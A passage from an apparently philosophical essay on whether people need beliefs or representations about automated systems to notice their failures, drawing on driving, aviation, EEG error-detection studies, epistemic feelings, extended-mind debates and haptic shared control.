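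Jovchevski and colleagues address a related objection to the idea of strong bias, that people unsure of their own judgement may be rational to defer to a machine. Their main example is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, an expert replaced an independent estimate with the AI's. The change made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as biased. They answer the objection by arguing that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what a system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels.

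That standard is sensible, but 38 bad outcomes don't show that the experts failed to meet it. Someone who defers to a very good system will sometimes do worse as a result, so deferring has to be judged over all the cases, including those where it helped. A split of 29 to 38 is close enough to even that it could be due to chance. The paper's invented example of a loan officer is more convincing. He knows that an AI system learned from data with too few people in irregular work, yet he defers to it about an applicant who does such work. He has a true belief about the system's weakness and doesn't use it, much like the drivers who took the course and then waited for the car to steer.

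### Catching the failure without a view of the machine

If a false expectation makes people miss a failure, it doesn't follow that they need a true one to catch it. A driver who expects the car to steer around a bag leaves the steering to it, but a driver with no expectation may see the bag and steer, as he would in any other car.

The test-track results are consistent with this. Victor and colleagues report that the trust ratings of drivers who avoided the object averaged 3.84, with a standard deviation of 2.09. Ratings with that average can vary so widely only if some are above 5, so some drivers said they had trusted the car a good deal but still avoided the object. In the first experiment, two of the six drivers who steered away from the dummy didn't know they had done so. These two may have been reacting to the automatic braking, since only one of the six steered before it began. But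 their steering apparently didn't depend on a conscious judgement that the car had failed.

Drivers can also notice many errors using only their expectations about the road. A driver who knows where the lane is can notice the car drifting out of it. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla driver describes the car braking from 80 to about 40 miles an hour on an interstate in perfect weather. Anyone who could see that the road was clear would have found this wrong, whether or not they knew how the car detected obstacles.

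A pilot could use an expected altitude the way the ship's officer uses the pencilled position. If she has heard only that the descent starts at 14:20, and the aircraft is still level at 14:25, she will notice that the descent is late without having considered which system is flying or in what mode.

A defender of the belief requirement can reply that this works only for someone who is ready to act whatever the machine does. Supervisors usually let the automation act and step in when it fails to. To notice that a car has failed to brake, a driver needs some idea of when it would normally have braked, which is an expectation about the car.

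The reply is right about drivers who wait, but waiting can leave too little time. In the first experiment, the car began braking two seconds before it would have hit the dummy. Suppose a driver at 70 km/h sees at that moment that the car isn't braking and takes one second to react. He has about 19 metres left, but even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, he needs about 24 metres to stop. Drivers who steer around every obstacle as soon as they see it avoid this problem without having to predict what the car will do, but they give up some of the convenience of automated driving.

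### Failures that show only in the machine

VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH both keep the aircraft level in cruise. Until the descent point, a pilot cannot detect the wrong mode by comparing the altitude with what they expected, because the altitude is correct. Only the letters on the display differ. The four pilots who corrected the mode before that point could not have noticed the error by watching the flight path.

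Other faults are also invisible at first. A disconnected alarm is as silent as a working one that hasn't been triggered, and the Royal Majesty's two position estimates agreed, which looked reassuring to anyone who didn't know they shared a source. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the machine is in a different mode but nothing outside it has changed, so the user needs to know about the mode and have some way of detecting it.

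Such knowledge also helps people prepare for failures that will soon become visible. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify situations in which their car's automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed how they monitored before these failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable failures. This fits the idea that a good mental model helps people anticipate failures. But every driver was trained, so the comparison can't show how much the training contributed, and the predictable failures may have been easier to anticipate even without it.

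A pilot can follow a rule instead of relying on this knowledge, just as an officer can follow a rule to compare positions every hour. An airline could require pilots to read the mode aloud before the descent and change it if it isn't PTH. But if the aircraft entered a mode that the rule didn't cover, the pilot would need beliefs about the automation to work out what the aircraft would do next.

Where the rule does apply, a defender of the belief requirement can say that the pilot still expects something of the system, because the display is part of the system. This seems right for a pilot who would say, if asked, that the display should show PTH. It is less clear for a pilot who has seen those letters before hundreds of descents and now reacts to the wrong ones before thinking of the right ones, as a reader reacts to a misspelt word.

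## Error signals and feelings that fall short of belief

If a pilot can react to the wrong mode letters before thinking of the right ones, she registers a fault before she believes anything about it. Recordings of brain activity show such early reactions to both people's own mistakes and those of machines. But a quick reaction might still depend on a belief the person already held, so its speed alone doesn't show that people can notice failures without beliefs.

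### How the brain responds to errors

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. The brain's response to a single event is usually hard to pick out, so researchers average recordings from many trials. To study errors, they often use the flanker task, in which a person presses a key to show which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows on either side. People make most of their mistakes when those arrows point the other way.

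Within a tenth of a second of a mistake, a negative voltage called the error-related negativity peaks over the front and middle of the scalp. Many researchers think it reflects automatic error detection that the person is not aware of. A positive voltage, the error positivity, follows and seems to occur as the person's attention turns to the error.

In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) tested whether a machine's mistakes produce similar responses. They recorded EEG from 21 people and analysed the data from 19. Participants alternated between doing the flanker task and watching four algorithms do it. When watching, they saw an arrow, and then one of two circles lit up to show the algorithm's answer. Two algorithms were right 90 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. At each accuracy level, a cover story credited one algorithm to top programmers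 and the other to poor ones.

| Response | When measured | After errors (microvolts) | After correct answers (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, early | 4–44 ms after the key press | −6.8 | 3.2 |
| Own answer, later | 150–210 ms after the key press | 7.8 | −1.3 |
| Algorithm's answer, early | 202–242 ms after the circle lit up | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Algorithm's answer, later | 286–346 ms after the circle lit up | 5.0 | 0.7 |

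In the early response, people's own errors differed from their correct answers by about 10 microvolts, compared with 2 for the algorithms' errors. In the later response, the difference was about 9 microvolts for people's own errors and 4 for the algorithms'. The responses to the algorithms probably came later because an observer has to see the circle light up, whereas someone pressing a key already has information about their own movement.

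Otherwise the two kinds of response look alike. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review, reports that most studies of machine errors found at least one of the two responses people show when they watch someone else make a mistake. Zubarev (2018) compared people's own movement errors with errors by a brain–computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands. Both kinds of error activated largely the same brain areas, and Zubarev concluded that a single system compares outcomes with internal predictions, wherever the information comes from.

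### What the observer has to expect

The early response to an algorithm's error came about a tenth of a second before the later one. If the usual interpretation is right, the observer's brain registered the error before the observer was aware of it, so the belief "the algorithm got that wrong" came after detection. However, the belief requirement concerns attitudes held before the error, and these participants had already formed attitudes toward the algorithms. They rated their trust in each algorithm after every block they watched, and quickly learned which ones were good.

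Participants didn't need opinions about the algorithm to register an error. Someone who sees an arrow point left and the right-hand circle light up can detect the mismatch without them, just as the officer with the pencilled position can notice a missing buoy. The early response fits this explanation, since it did not differ measurably with the algorithm's reliability or its cover story. But de Visser and colleagues note that this response was small and that they may have missed an effect.

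The later response did depend on reliability. For the algorithms that were right 90 per cent of the time, responses to errors and correct answers differed by 6.1 microvolts, compared with 2.4 for the less reliable pair. The cover story made no detectable difference, but it had affected trust ratings only at the start, so a lasting belief about an algorithm might still have an effect. The later response was also larger when participants gave higher trust ratings, but the relationship was weak (0.18 on a standardised scale) and may have arisen only because reliability affected both.

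Reliability may have had an effect because the participants' brains held an expectation about each algorithm, or simply because they responded more strongly to a rare event, as they might to an occasional high note in a series of low ones. Rarity does not seem to explain all responses to errors. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, describe a virtual-reality experiment by Pezzetta and colleagues in which an avatar's actions went wrong 70 per cent of the time. The errors still produced more theta activity, a slow rhythm, over the front of the brain. The participants' brains could have been comparing each action with what the avatar was meant to do, which would not require predicting that it would succeed.

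Brains also seem to track how good a source is. Caltech reports a brain-imaging experiment by Boorman and colleagues in which a network of regions made and updated predictions about the expertise of both people and algorithms. Images of brain activity can't show by themselves whether these predictions were beliefs. Researchers could test this by giving two algorithms borders whose colours differ too slightly for participants to notice. If the error response came to differ with the colour, but participants could neither say nor bet correctly which answers came from the better algorithm, their brains would be tracking its reliability without a belief about it.

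### Weaker responses to machines

People may respond less strongly to a machine's errors than to another person's. In *Human or not human?* (2019), Bertille Somon and colleagues had people watch a human and an automated system do a version of the flanker task with vertical arrows, at two levels of difficulty. Errors by either one produced a negative voltage followed by a positive one, but the positive response was significantly smaller for the system's errors. Responses to errors were also weaker in the difficult condition, whether the human or the system made them.

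In their later paper, Somon and colleagues suggest that complacency towards machines could reduce this response. They also list other possible influences, including empathy and how similar the observer feels to whoever made the mistake. These might make another person's error more striking without making people worse at spotting a machine's.

An exploratory experiment found the opposite. In *Coordinating with a robot partner affects neural processing related to action monitoring*, people worked with a partner to keep a ball on a circular track, and the researchers occasionally knocked it off course. Brain responses were stronger when the partner was a robot. The shared goal may matter, since Musco (2025) found that working towards one increased monitoring of both human and non-human partners, but it wouldn't explain why responses were stronger with the robot. Human pairs also moved faster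 and strayed further from the track, so the two conditions differed in more than the kind of partner.

The pattern can also change with the task. In a 2022 experiment, Somon and colleagues used a simulated aircraft that chose the wrong way around obstacles in 40 per cent of trials. They expected errors to produce a larger voltage response than correct choices. In the 18 people they analysed, errors produced a smaller response, although theta activity was higher. A larger voltage response is therefore not a general sign that someone has noticed an error.

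### From a brain response to an action

This evidence does not show how people would act on what their brains register. De Visser and colleagues did not test whether a larger response made participants less willing to follow an algorithm later. In the aircraft experiment, the simulation froze after each choice, and participants waited a second before judging the choice. The pause kept brain activity from hand movements out of the recordings, but it also meant the researchers couldn't measure how quickly people would have stepped in.

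The participants were also looking for errors. Those watching the algorithms had to say whether the last answer was right eight times in each block of 160 trials. People at work often have other things to do, and someone who doesn't see the circle light up has no error response to it.

A machine can sometimes use a person's brain response to an error before the person acts. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which a computer classified people's EEG signals while they watched a robot reach for one of two targets. When the computer detected an error response, the robot could switch targets mid-reach. This worked only because the person was watching and knew which target was right.

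### Feelings about one's own thinking

Brain responses are subpersonal, but people are often aware of a feeling that something is off before they can say what. An officer might copy a position on to the chart and feel uneasy about it without knowing why. Philosophers call such feelings epistemic feelings. They include the sense that a name is about to come back, the feeling that an answer is right and the uncertainty that follows a hasty decision.

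In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea reviews evidence that such feelings affect what people do next. In one common experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge which way most of them are going. Their confidence is a fairly good guide to whether they are right, and it affects how they bet on their answer and whether they pay for more information. Animals and infants also show signs of monitoring their own memory or decisions, although they lack concepts such as belief or accuracy.

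These feelings could help people decide whether to accept information from outside. In *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*, Arango-Muñoz argues that a positive or negative feeling guides people in deciding whether to endorse an answer they have retrieved, whether from memory or from something like a notebook. For example, someone may recall Sydney as the capital of Australia but not accept that answer. Researchers disagree about whether these feelings have to be conscious. The psychologist Asher Koriat holds that they are, while Lynne Reder and colleagues argue that they influence behaviour too quickly to be conscious.

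### A feeling of reliability

Shea's own proposal is about inference, specifically what is missing when one thought causes another without seeming to support it. In an example from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, an anxious man thinks that he is having so much fun, and then finds himself concluding that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow from it.

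One answer is that the man lacks a belief that the conclusion follows. But if every inference needed such a belief, the belief would act as a further premise, and the thinker would need another belief to get from the enlarged set of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian avoids this regress by making the belief tacit. Shea replies that a tacit belief would not explain why the two cases feel different, and that many people who reason well couldn't state it. The other answer is that good reasoning is just more flexible than a chain of thoughts, but this doesn't explain why the cases feel different either.

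Shea therefore suggests that a feeling of reliability or unreliability accompanies each conscious inference. The process that produces the conclusion also produces the feeling, which affects how confident the thinker is and whether they stop to reconsider. The feeling changes with experience, so a way of reasoning that keeps leading to contradictions, failed plans or puzzled looks from other people comes to feel less reliable. Shea offers this account as a hypothesis that extends research on other epistemic feelings.

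Shea thinks such feelings can also accompany steps that depend on subject matter rather than logic, such as the step from "this is a whale" to "this is a mammal". An officer's step from "the receiver shows this position" to "the ship is here" seems similar. After several voyages with poor reception, that step might begin to feel unreliable, and he might look at another instrument without first believing that the receiver is faulty.

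The regress shows that a person can't need a belief about the reliability of every step in their thinking. This doesn't refute the belief requirement, because the officer might still need a belief about his receiver. Shea's account describes a form of monitoring that could work without one. But it would be slow to help with a first silent failure, because nothing in the officer's experience would make the step feel different until something went wrong that he could notice.

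### Why a feeling can be wrong

Shea argues that the feeling of reliability is a representation. It tends to accompany reliable inferences, though not perfectly, and this link makes its effects on confidence and further checking useful. Shea treats what a signal correlates with and the role it plays, taken together, as good evidence of what it represents. The feeling therefore has a correctness condition, roughly "this transition is reliable", meaning that the conclusion is likely to be true if the premises are. The feeling is incorrect if it accompanies an unreliable inference.

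The theorist puts this condition into words, and the thinker need not. The feeling has no parts corresponding to "transition" or "reliable", and the same feeling can accompany quite different inferences. A person can have it without any idea what it is about. Shea thinks it is conscious, so it is not subpersonal, but it is simpler than a belief or an expectation. In the officer's case, it would also be about his own step in thought and only indirectly about the receiver. If Shea is right, an officer who checks because of this feeling meets the representation requirement without meeting the belief requirement.

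One could object that these feelings track how easily an answer comes to mind and how familiar it is, rather than whether it is right. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Shea reports that how right such an answer feels depends largely on how quickly and easily it came, but also on how familiar it is and whether others would agree. People are also less likely to reconsider an answer that feels right.

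Shea accepts that the feelings are imperfect, but thinks they track accuracy well enough to be useful. They are also somewhat sensitive to logic. People feel surer of a conclusion when it follows validly, and seem to register a conflict between an intuitive answer and a logical rule. Ease can indicate accuracy because experience makes successful ways of reasoning easier. Students of logic, for example, become more fluent in valid forms of argument that they once found awkward, and less fluent in some invalid ones. People can also learn not to trust the feeling in some settings, such as a test with trick questions.

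The objector could reply that the feeling represents ease correctly rather than reliability badly. Shea's best response is that ease alone wouldn't explain why the feeling should control how much people check, since checking less because a step was easy is sensible only if easy steps are usually reliable. This argument depends on Shea's view of how a state's role bears on its content, which someone who denies that mental representations exist would reject.

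Even if Shea is right about content, the objection matters in practice. A GPS position is just as easy to read during a silent failure, and a wrong answer from an AI system can be as fluent as a right one. People are most likely to feel useful doubt when the failure also makes the system's output strange or hard to use.

### Monitoring what people say

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about testimony, meaning anything people tell one another. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argues that a hearer who believes a speaker without assessing them is gullible. The hearer has to monitor the speaker for signs of insincerity or ignorance. This needn't be a deliberate investigation, and Fricker allows that hearers often pick up on cues they couldn't identify afterwards. But the hearer should come to judge that the speaker is trustworthy on the matter, and be able to defend that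 judgement at least roughly.

Fricker's opponents hold that hearers are entitled to believe what people tell them unless they have a reason not to. She objects that this leaves no proper place for monitoring. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply in *Monitoring and Anti-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2006) that this entitlement is compatible with monitoring. A hearer can be ready to react to signs of trouble without first collecting evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, and much of this readiness can operate below the level of belief. Monitoring depends on whether the hearer would have become doubtful if there had been signs that the speaker was lying or confused.

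Suppose a lookout tells an officer there is a light to port. On Fricker's account, the officer should have some belief-like attitude about the lookout's trustworthiness, though he may have formed it quickly and from cues he can't name. On Goldberg and Henderson's account, he needs no such attitude, as long as he is sensitive to warning signs and would have paused at slurred speech or a long hesitation.

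Both accounts concern when a hearer is justified in believing a speaker, so neither shows what people need to catch a liar. Still, Goldberg and Henderson's readiness describes well what a user without beliefs about a machine might have. That readiness is less useful when the source gives few signs of trouble. A lookout who was guessing might hesitate, but the Royal Majesty's receiver gave no sign that noticeable.

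### Getting credit for what a tool tells you

The philosopher Andy Clark faces a related problem because he thinks a tool can become part of a person's mind. In a well-known example from Clark and David Chalmers, Otto has a poor memory and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. A review in NDPR (2018), an online journal of philosophy book reviews, lists Clark's conditions for this. The tool must be reliably available and typically used, the user must accept what it provides more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to get at when needed.

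The second condition is hard to reconcile with the popular view that knowledge is a success that the knower deserves some credit for. If Otto stops to ask whether each entry is right, he is treating the notebook as a source to consult and not as his memory. If he never asks, it is less clear why he deserves credit when the address is correct. In *What 'Extended Me' Knows* (2015), Clark argues that this tension is real, but that the user can resolve it without conscious checking. Unconscious processes can track how reliable different sources are and adjust their influence. Otto could then use the notebook without thinking about it, while his brain helped keep his beliefs accurate.

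Some philosophers in the collection that NDPR reviewed require less of the user, and others require more. Duncan Pritchard holds that knowledge requires the exercise of a cognitive ability but not reflection, so a child could gain knowledge through night-vision glasses that had become integrated with the child's other abilities. J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup add a fourth condition to Clark's, that the user must have a reliable and non-circular endorsement of the tool's reliability. Otto would struggle to meet this condition, because he can't use the notebook to confirm its own reliability and his memory is too poor to confirm it.

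Clark's solution doesn't entirely avoid this problem. A process below awareness also needs something to compare the notebook with, and Otto's memory provides little. The process could use other information, such as an unfamiliar street name or the absence of a museum when he arrives.

Isaac Record and Boaz Miller question whether people accept what their tools provide as automatically as Clark's second condition requires. They examine how drivers navigate by phone and argue that responsible use involves checking, especially when much is at stake. A driver who follows the phone but glances at the road signs does not meet the condition, though she may be more likely to catch a wrong turn.

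Whether Otto would notice an error depends on what signs it leaves. If someone changed the museum's address in different ink, he might feel uneasy about the entry before he knew why. He would walk to the wrong street without sensing anything wrong if they copied his handwriting perfectly.

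## Noticing failure through physical contact with a tool

Otto has to read his notebook, so he can notice an error in it only from how the page looks or where he ends up by following it. People who hold a tool get more direct information. If a hammer's head works loose, the handle twists in the carpenter's grip at the next blow, and she stops. She seems to have needed no belief about the hammer beforehand, and some philosophers and psychologists think she needed no representation of it either. If they are right, and the same explanation applies to automated machines, people can notice failures without meeting even the representation requirement.

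### Equipment in use and equipment that breaks down

On this view, the carpenter and the hammer form a single control loop. She swings the hammer, it hits the nail, and the jolt travels back up the handle in time to shape her next swing. A fault disturbs this loop, so the same swing has a different result and the small adjustments that used to keep the hammer steady no longer work. This disturbance is enough to make her stop, so she doesn't have to compare the hammer with a stored description of a working one.

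The idea owes much to the philosopher Martin Heidegger. *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (Dotov, Nie and Chemero, 2010) explains his account before testing part of it. When a carpenter's hammering goes well, her hammer is "ready-to-hand", and she attends to what she is building rather than to the hammer. When the work goes badly, the hammer becomes "unready-to-hand". She is still trying to hammer, but now she notices that the hammer is too heavy or the nails too soft. If she puts the work aside and considers the hammer's shape or colour, it is "present-at-hand".

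The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Heidegger's account to criticise early AI programs, which stored knowledge as lists of statements, such as that a hammer is made of steel and weighs 22 ounces. A carpenter at work usually isn't aware of such facts, but her brain might still keep track of the hammer's weight. Heidegger's account therefore counts against the idea that people have conscious beliefs about the tools they are using, but not against the idea that they have subpersonal representations of them.

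### A computer mouse that misbehaves

Dotov and colleagues looked for the change from smooth use to breakdown in a simple video game. Players used a mouse pointer to herd a dot towards the middle of the screen while counting backwards aloud in threes. The dot fled from the pointer in a partly predictable way. About half a minute into each one-minute trial, the mouse malfunctioned for three seconds. The pointer still roughly followed the hand, but it jumped around its proper position.

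In the first experiment, six students played six trials each while a motion tracker recorded their hands. The researchers wanted to know how far the small variations in hand movement depended on earlier ones. In white noise, each variation is unrelated to those before it. In pink noise, traces of earlier variations persist over both short and long periods. To tell them apart, the researchers kept a running total of the hand's accelerations, cut it into blocks of n measurements, and calculated how far the total typically strayed from a straight line within a block. This distance, F, grows with the length of the block:

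F(n) ∝ n^α

If the blocks become four times as long, F doubles for white noise (α = 0.5) and quadruples for ideal pink noise (α = 1).

The researchers took a value of α above 0.5 as a sign that hand and mouse were working as one system, in which each part continually changes how the others behave. The value fell to just above 0.5 during the malfunction and recovered afterwards. The researchers think that its staying above 0.5 fits Heidegger's account, since a malfunctioning tool keeps some of its usefulness.

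The second experiment had 13 players and a six-second malfunction. The researchers analysed results from nine players, whose counting slowed during the malfunction and then recovered. They concluded that the mouse had begun to take up the players' attention, though they acknowledge measuring attention only indirectly.

A jumping pointer also makes the game harder, which could slow the counting and change the hand's movements regardless of what the players noticed. A useful control would be a trial in which the mouse worked but the target started jumping just as much. The results also don't rule out representations. If the players' brains were predicting where the pointer would go, the jumps would have violated those predictions and disturbed the hand's movements in the same way.

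Pink noise is also a doubtful sign that a person and a tool form one system. *Spectral convergence in tapping and physiological fluctuations* points out that similar noise appears in response times, finger tapping and many other biological and complex systems. In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021) say that one such pattern isn't enough to show that a person and a tool form one system. They studied blindfolded people who judged whether they could walk through a doorway by exploring it with a rod or with a device that vibrated more strongly near a surface. Hand movements showed similar patterns with both tools. In an earlier analysis, people using these tools judged more accurately than people using their eyes, but were less confident. People can evidently perceive well through a tool without much confidence in their judgements, though neither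 tool in this experiment failed.

*Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017) reports a follow-up to the mouse experiment that used a stronger disturbance and provides better evidence about attention. Players performed worse but remembered more features that were irrelevant to the task, and both results held in a second experiment. If the disturbance had only made the game more work, players should have had less attention for irrelevant features, so their attention had probably shifted away from the game.

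In *Bee-ing In the World*, Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand object to describing any of this as a breakdown, because people with a faulty mouse continue to interact with it, and their movements make sense as attempts to fix it or find out what is wrong. To study such changes in interaction, the researchers had ten students in virtual-reality headsets follow an invisible "bee" by its buzz, then removed the directional cues from the sound for 12 seconds without telling them. A measure closely related to α, applied to the tracking error, averaged 0.52 with the cues and 0.68 without. This shows that the tracking changed, but not that anyone noticed the missing cues. The error's pattern could have changed because the bee moved away from them.

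### Sharing a steering wheel

Many automated machines give the user's hands nothing to feel. Haptic shared control restores some contact by letting a driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel. The driver feels the motor's pushes and can overpower them. In a simple version, the motor pushes harder the further the car is from the automation's intended path:

motor's torque = gain × distance from the intended path

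A driver can feel a motor doing the wrong thing much more easily than one doing nothing. Suppose the gain is 2 newton metres of torque, or turning force, for each metre the car is off the path. If a faulty sensor reports that the car is a metre too far left when it is in the right place, the motor pushes to the right with 2 newton metres, and a driver who holds the wheel steady feels that push. If the motor instead stops working when the car is 10 centimetres off the path, the driver loses a push of only 0.2 newton metres.

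Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter tested the second kind of failure in a driving simulator in 2015. Their 32 participants each drove with no guidance, with two kinds of guidance that acted only when the car left a half-metre band, and with continuous guidance at two strengths. While it worked, every kind of guidance prevented errors of more than 0.7 metres, and continuous guidance kept the car closest to the middle of the lane. Towards the end of each drive, the researchers switched off the guidance without warning. Continuous guidance had made drivers more dependent on it, and they steered worse for a short time after losing it, but not after losing the occasional kinds.

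Holding the wheel did little to help the drivers in the Swedish test-track experiment, perhaps because holding a wheel is not the same as sharing control. Their car was steering much as it had for the previous half-hour, so the wheel gave them no unusual push.

### Signals, signs and symbols

In 1983, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen drew a related distinction between three ways an operator can use the same information. A signal guides movement directly, a sign triggers a learned action or rule, and a symbol supports reasoning about how something works. Rasmussen's example was a flow meter. An operator who turns a valve to keep the needle at a set point uses the reading as a signal. If the valve is closed but the needle is above zero, the operator may use the reading as a sign and recalibrate the meter by rule. If recalibration doesn't help, the operator may start to use the reading as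 a symbol and wonder whether there is a leak.

In these terms, a driver feels the motor's push as a signal. A pilot who reacts by habit to the wrong mode letters treats them as a sign, and one who works out what the aircraft will do next treats them as a symbol. Reasoning with symbols involves representations, so the case against requiring them for noticing failure is strongest for signals. But Rasmussen thought that even skilled movement depends on representations, because people can move quickly and smoothly only if they have an internal model of their surroundings that lets them act before feedback arrives.

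### Control without representation

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a steam-engine governor to show that good control doesn't always need an internal model. A spindle connected to the engine carries two hinged arms with balls on the ends. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If it slows down, they sink and open the valve. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed and calculating a correction. The governor has no separate steps of this kind. Its arms obey an equation:

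θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the arms' angle from vertical, θ′ is how fast it is changing and θ″ is how fast that rate is changing. The engine's speed is ω, n is the gearing, l is the arms' length, g is gravity and r is friction. When the engine runs steadily, θ′ and θ″ are zero, and cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long then settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times.

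Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, because the two continually change each other and match neatly only when the engine runs steadily. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve.

A broken connection makes Bechtel's reply more persuasive. If the belt that drives the governor's spindle comes off, the arms sink, the valve opens and the engine races. The arms are now where they would be if the engine had stopped, which looks very much like a false representation. Van Gelder could answer that it is false only by the engineer's standards. On either view, the governor is a poor model of noticing failure, because it responds to its own broken belt just as it would to a slow engine.

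### Learning from mistakes

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski accept that simple tracking, such as a cell moving towards a chemical, needs no representation, but they argue that learning from mistakes requires it. In their example, Alice waits for a bus that usually comes at 9:05, not knowing that the company cancelled the service the day before. Waiting won't get her to university, but she isn't being irrational. The best explanation is that she misrepresents her situation, which she couldn't do without the ability to represent things.

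Bielecka and Miłkowski extend the argument from beliefs to processes that people are unaware of. People often get better at a task without knowing how. If they improve because a representation becomes more accurate, then it must have been less accurate before. On this account, a driver who gradually learns how a shared steering wheel pushes would be correcting a subpersonal model of the wheel.

Someone who rejects representations can describe the same learning as a change in how strongly the driver's arms respond to the wheel. Jonas's checking habit weakened in a similar way, without him estimating anything. Bielecka and Miłkowski allow that some control systems revise their models through feedback without being sensitive to what the models represent.

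The driving-simulator experiment can be read either way. When continuous guidance stopped, drivers may have supplied too little force because their brains still expected the motor to help. That error would come from a wrong expectation and would support the representation requirement. But the drivers may just have tuned their movements to a wheel with a motor, so the same movements worked poorly without it. Similarly, a governor adjusted for one engine performs badly on another, though few people would say that it has false expectations.

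Experimenters could help to decide between these readings by telling drivers that the motor was about to stop. If drivers used the right force in their first movement after it stopped, retuning through feedback could not explain this, because they would not yet have had any feedback from the unassisted wheel. If they needed practice to find the right force, retuning would remain a good explanation. Even if the warning worked, it would show only that people can use representations to prepare for a failure, and they might still be able to feel the motor stop without any.

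Bielecka and Miłkowski hold that sensitivity to accuracy is clearer when a system checks a model against several sources of feedback. Having several sources also helps in noticing failures. A driver who feels the wheel pull left on a road that looks straight can suspect the motor. The governor has only one source of information about the engine, so it has nothing to check that information against.

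### Responding to what is missing

In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted that a creature can often respond to things around it without representing them, but argued that some problems are "representation-hungry". These include reasoning about absent, imaginary or merely possible things. An absent thing can't act on anyone's senses, so something inside the person has to stand in for it. Noticing a silent failure seems to be a problem of this kind, because the user has to notice that an alarm hasn't sounded or a buoy hasn't appeared.

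People feel some absences as changes. When an engine stops humming or a wheel goes slack, the person operating it senses a difference from a moment before. Someone walking when the ground collapses feels the loss of support without needing a mental representation of the missing ground. Physical contact is valuable partly because it lets people feel some failures that would otherwise give no sign.

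This reply doesn't work for a buoy that was never in view, since the officer still needs some indication that it is due. Anti-representationalists could point to a list of buoy times kept on the bridge, but the list is also a representation, even though it is outside his head, and he still has to read it and connect it with the empty water. So he very probably needs a representation, even if the walker doesn't.

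### When touch is enough

Physical contact reveals failures best when the feedback is continuous, fast and strong enough to feel. A driver can correct a pull on the wheel within a second, but could not steer properly if the feedback arrived ten seconds late. The Royal Majesty's sideways drift was too slow and steady for anyone to feel, unlike the sudden veer that made the second officer take over the steering.

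Automation can take away what an operator would feel through the controls by making the corrections itself. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left, until the wheel would turn no further. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. A pilot flying by hand would have had to hold the wheel to the left with increasing force, and would have felt that something was wrong well before the aircraft rolled over.

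Returning control to the pilot restores the feel of the controls only after the situation has become dangerous. With a shared control, the pilot could feel the growing effort from the start, but only by keeping their hands on it. Shared control also wouldn't help with a position error like the Royal Majesty's, because an aircraft on the wrong course can handle normally.

### Tools that people stop noticing

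Designers often want a tool to disappear from the user's attention, as Heidegger's hammer does. The philosopher Michael Wheeler objects to this goal for some tools that contain AI. An image-recognition system may classify a picture of a car correctly, then fail to recognise the car after changes too small for a person to see. Wheeler imagines a wearable device that is prone to similar mistakes when it classifies situations, and that shows the results in the user's field of view. If the user has stopped noticing the device, its odd classifications could guide their actions until it is too late to put things right. The user would feel no disturbance, because they and the device would still be interacting smoothly.

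The effect resembles the unquestioning trust that Nguyen describes. Wheeler therefore recommends that such devices sometimes draw attention to themselves without interrupting the user, as spoken directions do for drivers. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018) similarly argue in *The Over-Extended Mind* that some disruption in the flow of information between people and digital tools can be good design.

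In *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, Andrada argues that skilled tool use can include conscious attention, that this attention need not take much effort, and that people experience their tools in different ways. If so, users could monitor a device without becoming clumsy with it.

Wheeler also considers the view that a tool can be part of a person's mind only if the person doesn't notice it in use, which implies that making a device noticeable keeps it outside the user's mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, argue that going unnoticed is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be part of the mind. Wheeler's practical advice doesn't depend on which view is right, because a user can miss an unnoticed tool's errors whether or not the tool is part of the mind. The harder problem is keeping the tool noticeable,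 because people can learn to ignore any prompt that appears often enough, as the Royal Majesty's officers may have done with the letters on the receiver.

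## Noticing errors in AI advice and in the work of AI agents

A driver can feel a steering wheel pull the wrong way, but a wrong diagnosis on a screen gives no physical sign of the error. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not they are right. AI agents also use tools to act for a person, such as by editing files or running commands, and they may take dozens of steps before anyone looks. Users of either can still compare the output with what they know about the subject, look up its sources and watch for contradictions. They can also be wary where the system tends to fail, but only this last method clearly requires a belief about the system itself.

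### Errors that read like correct answers

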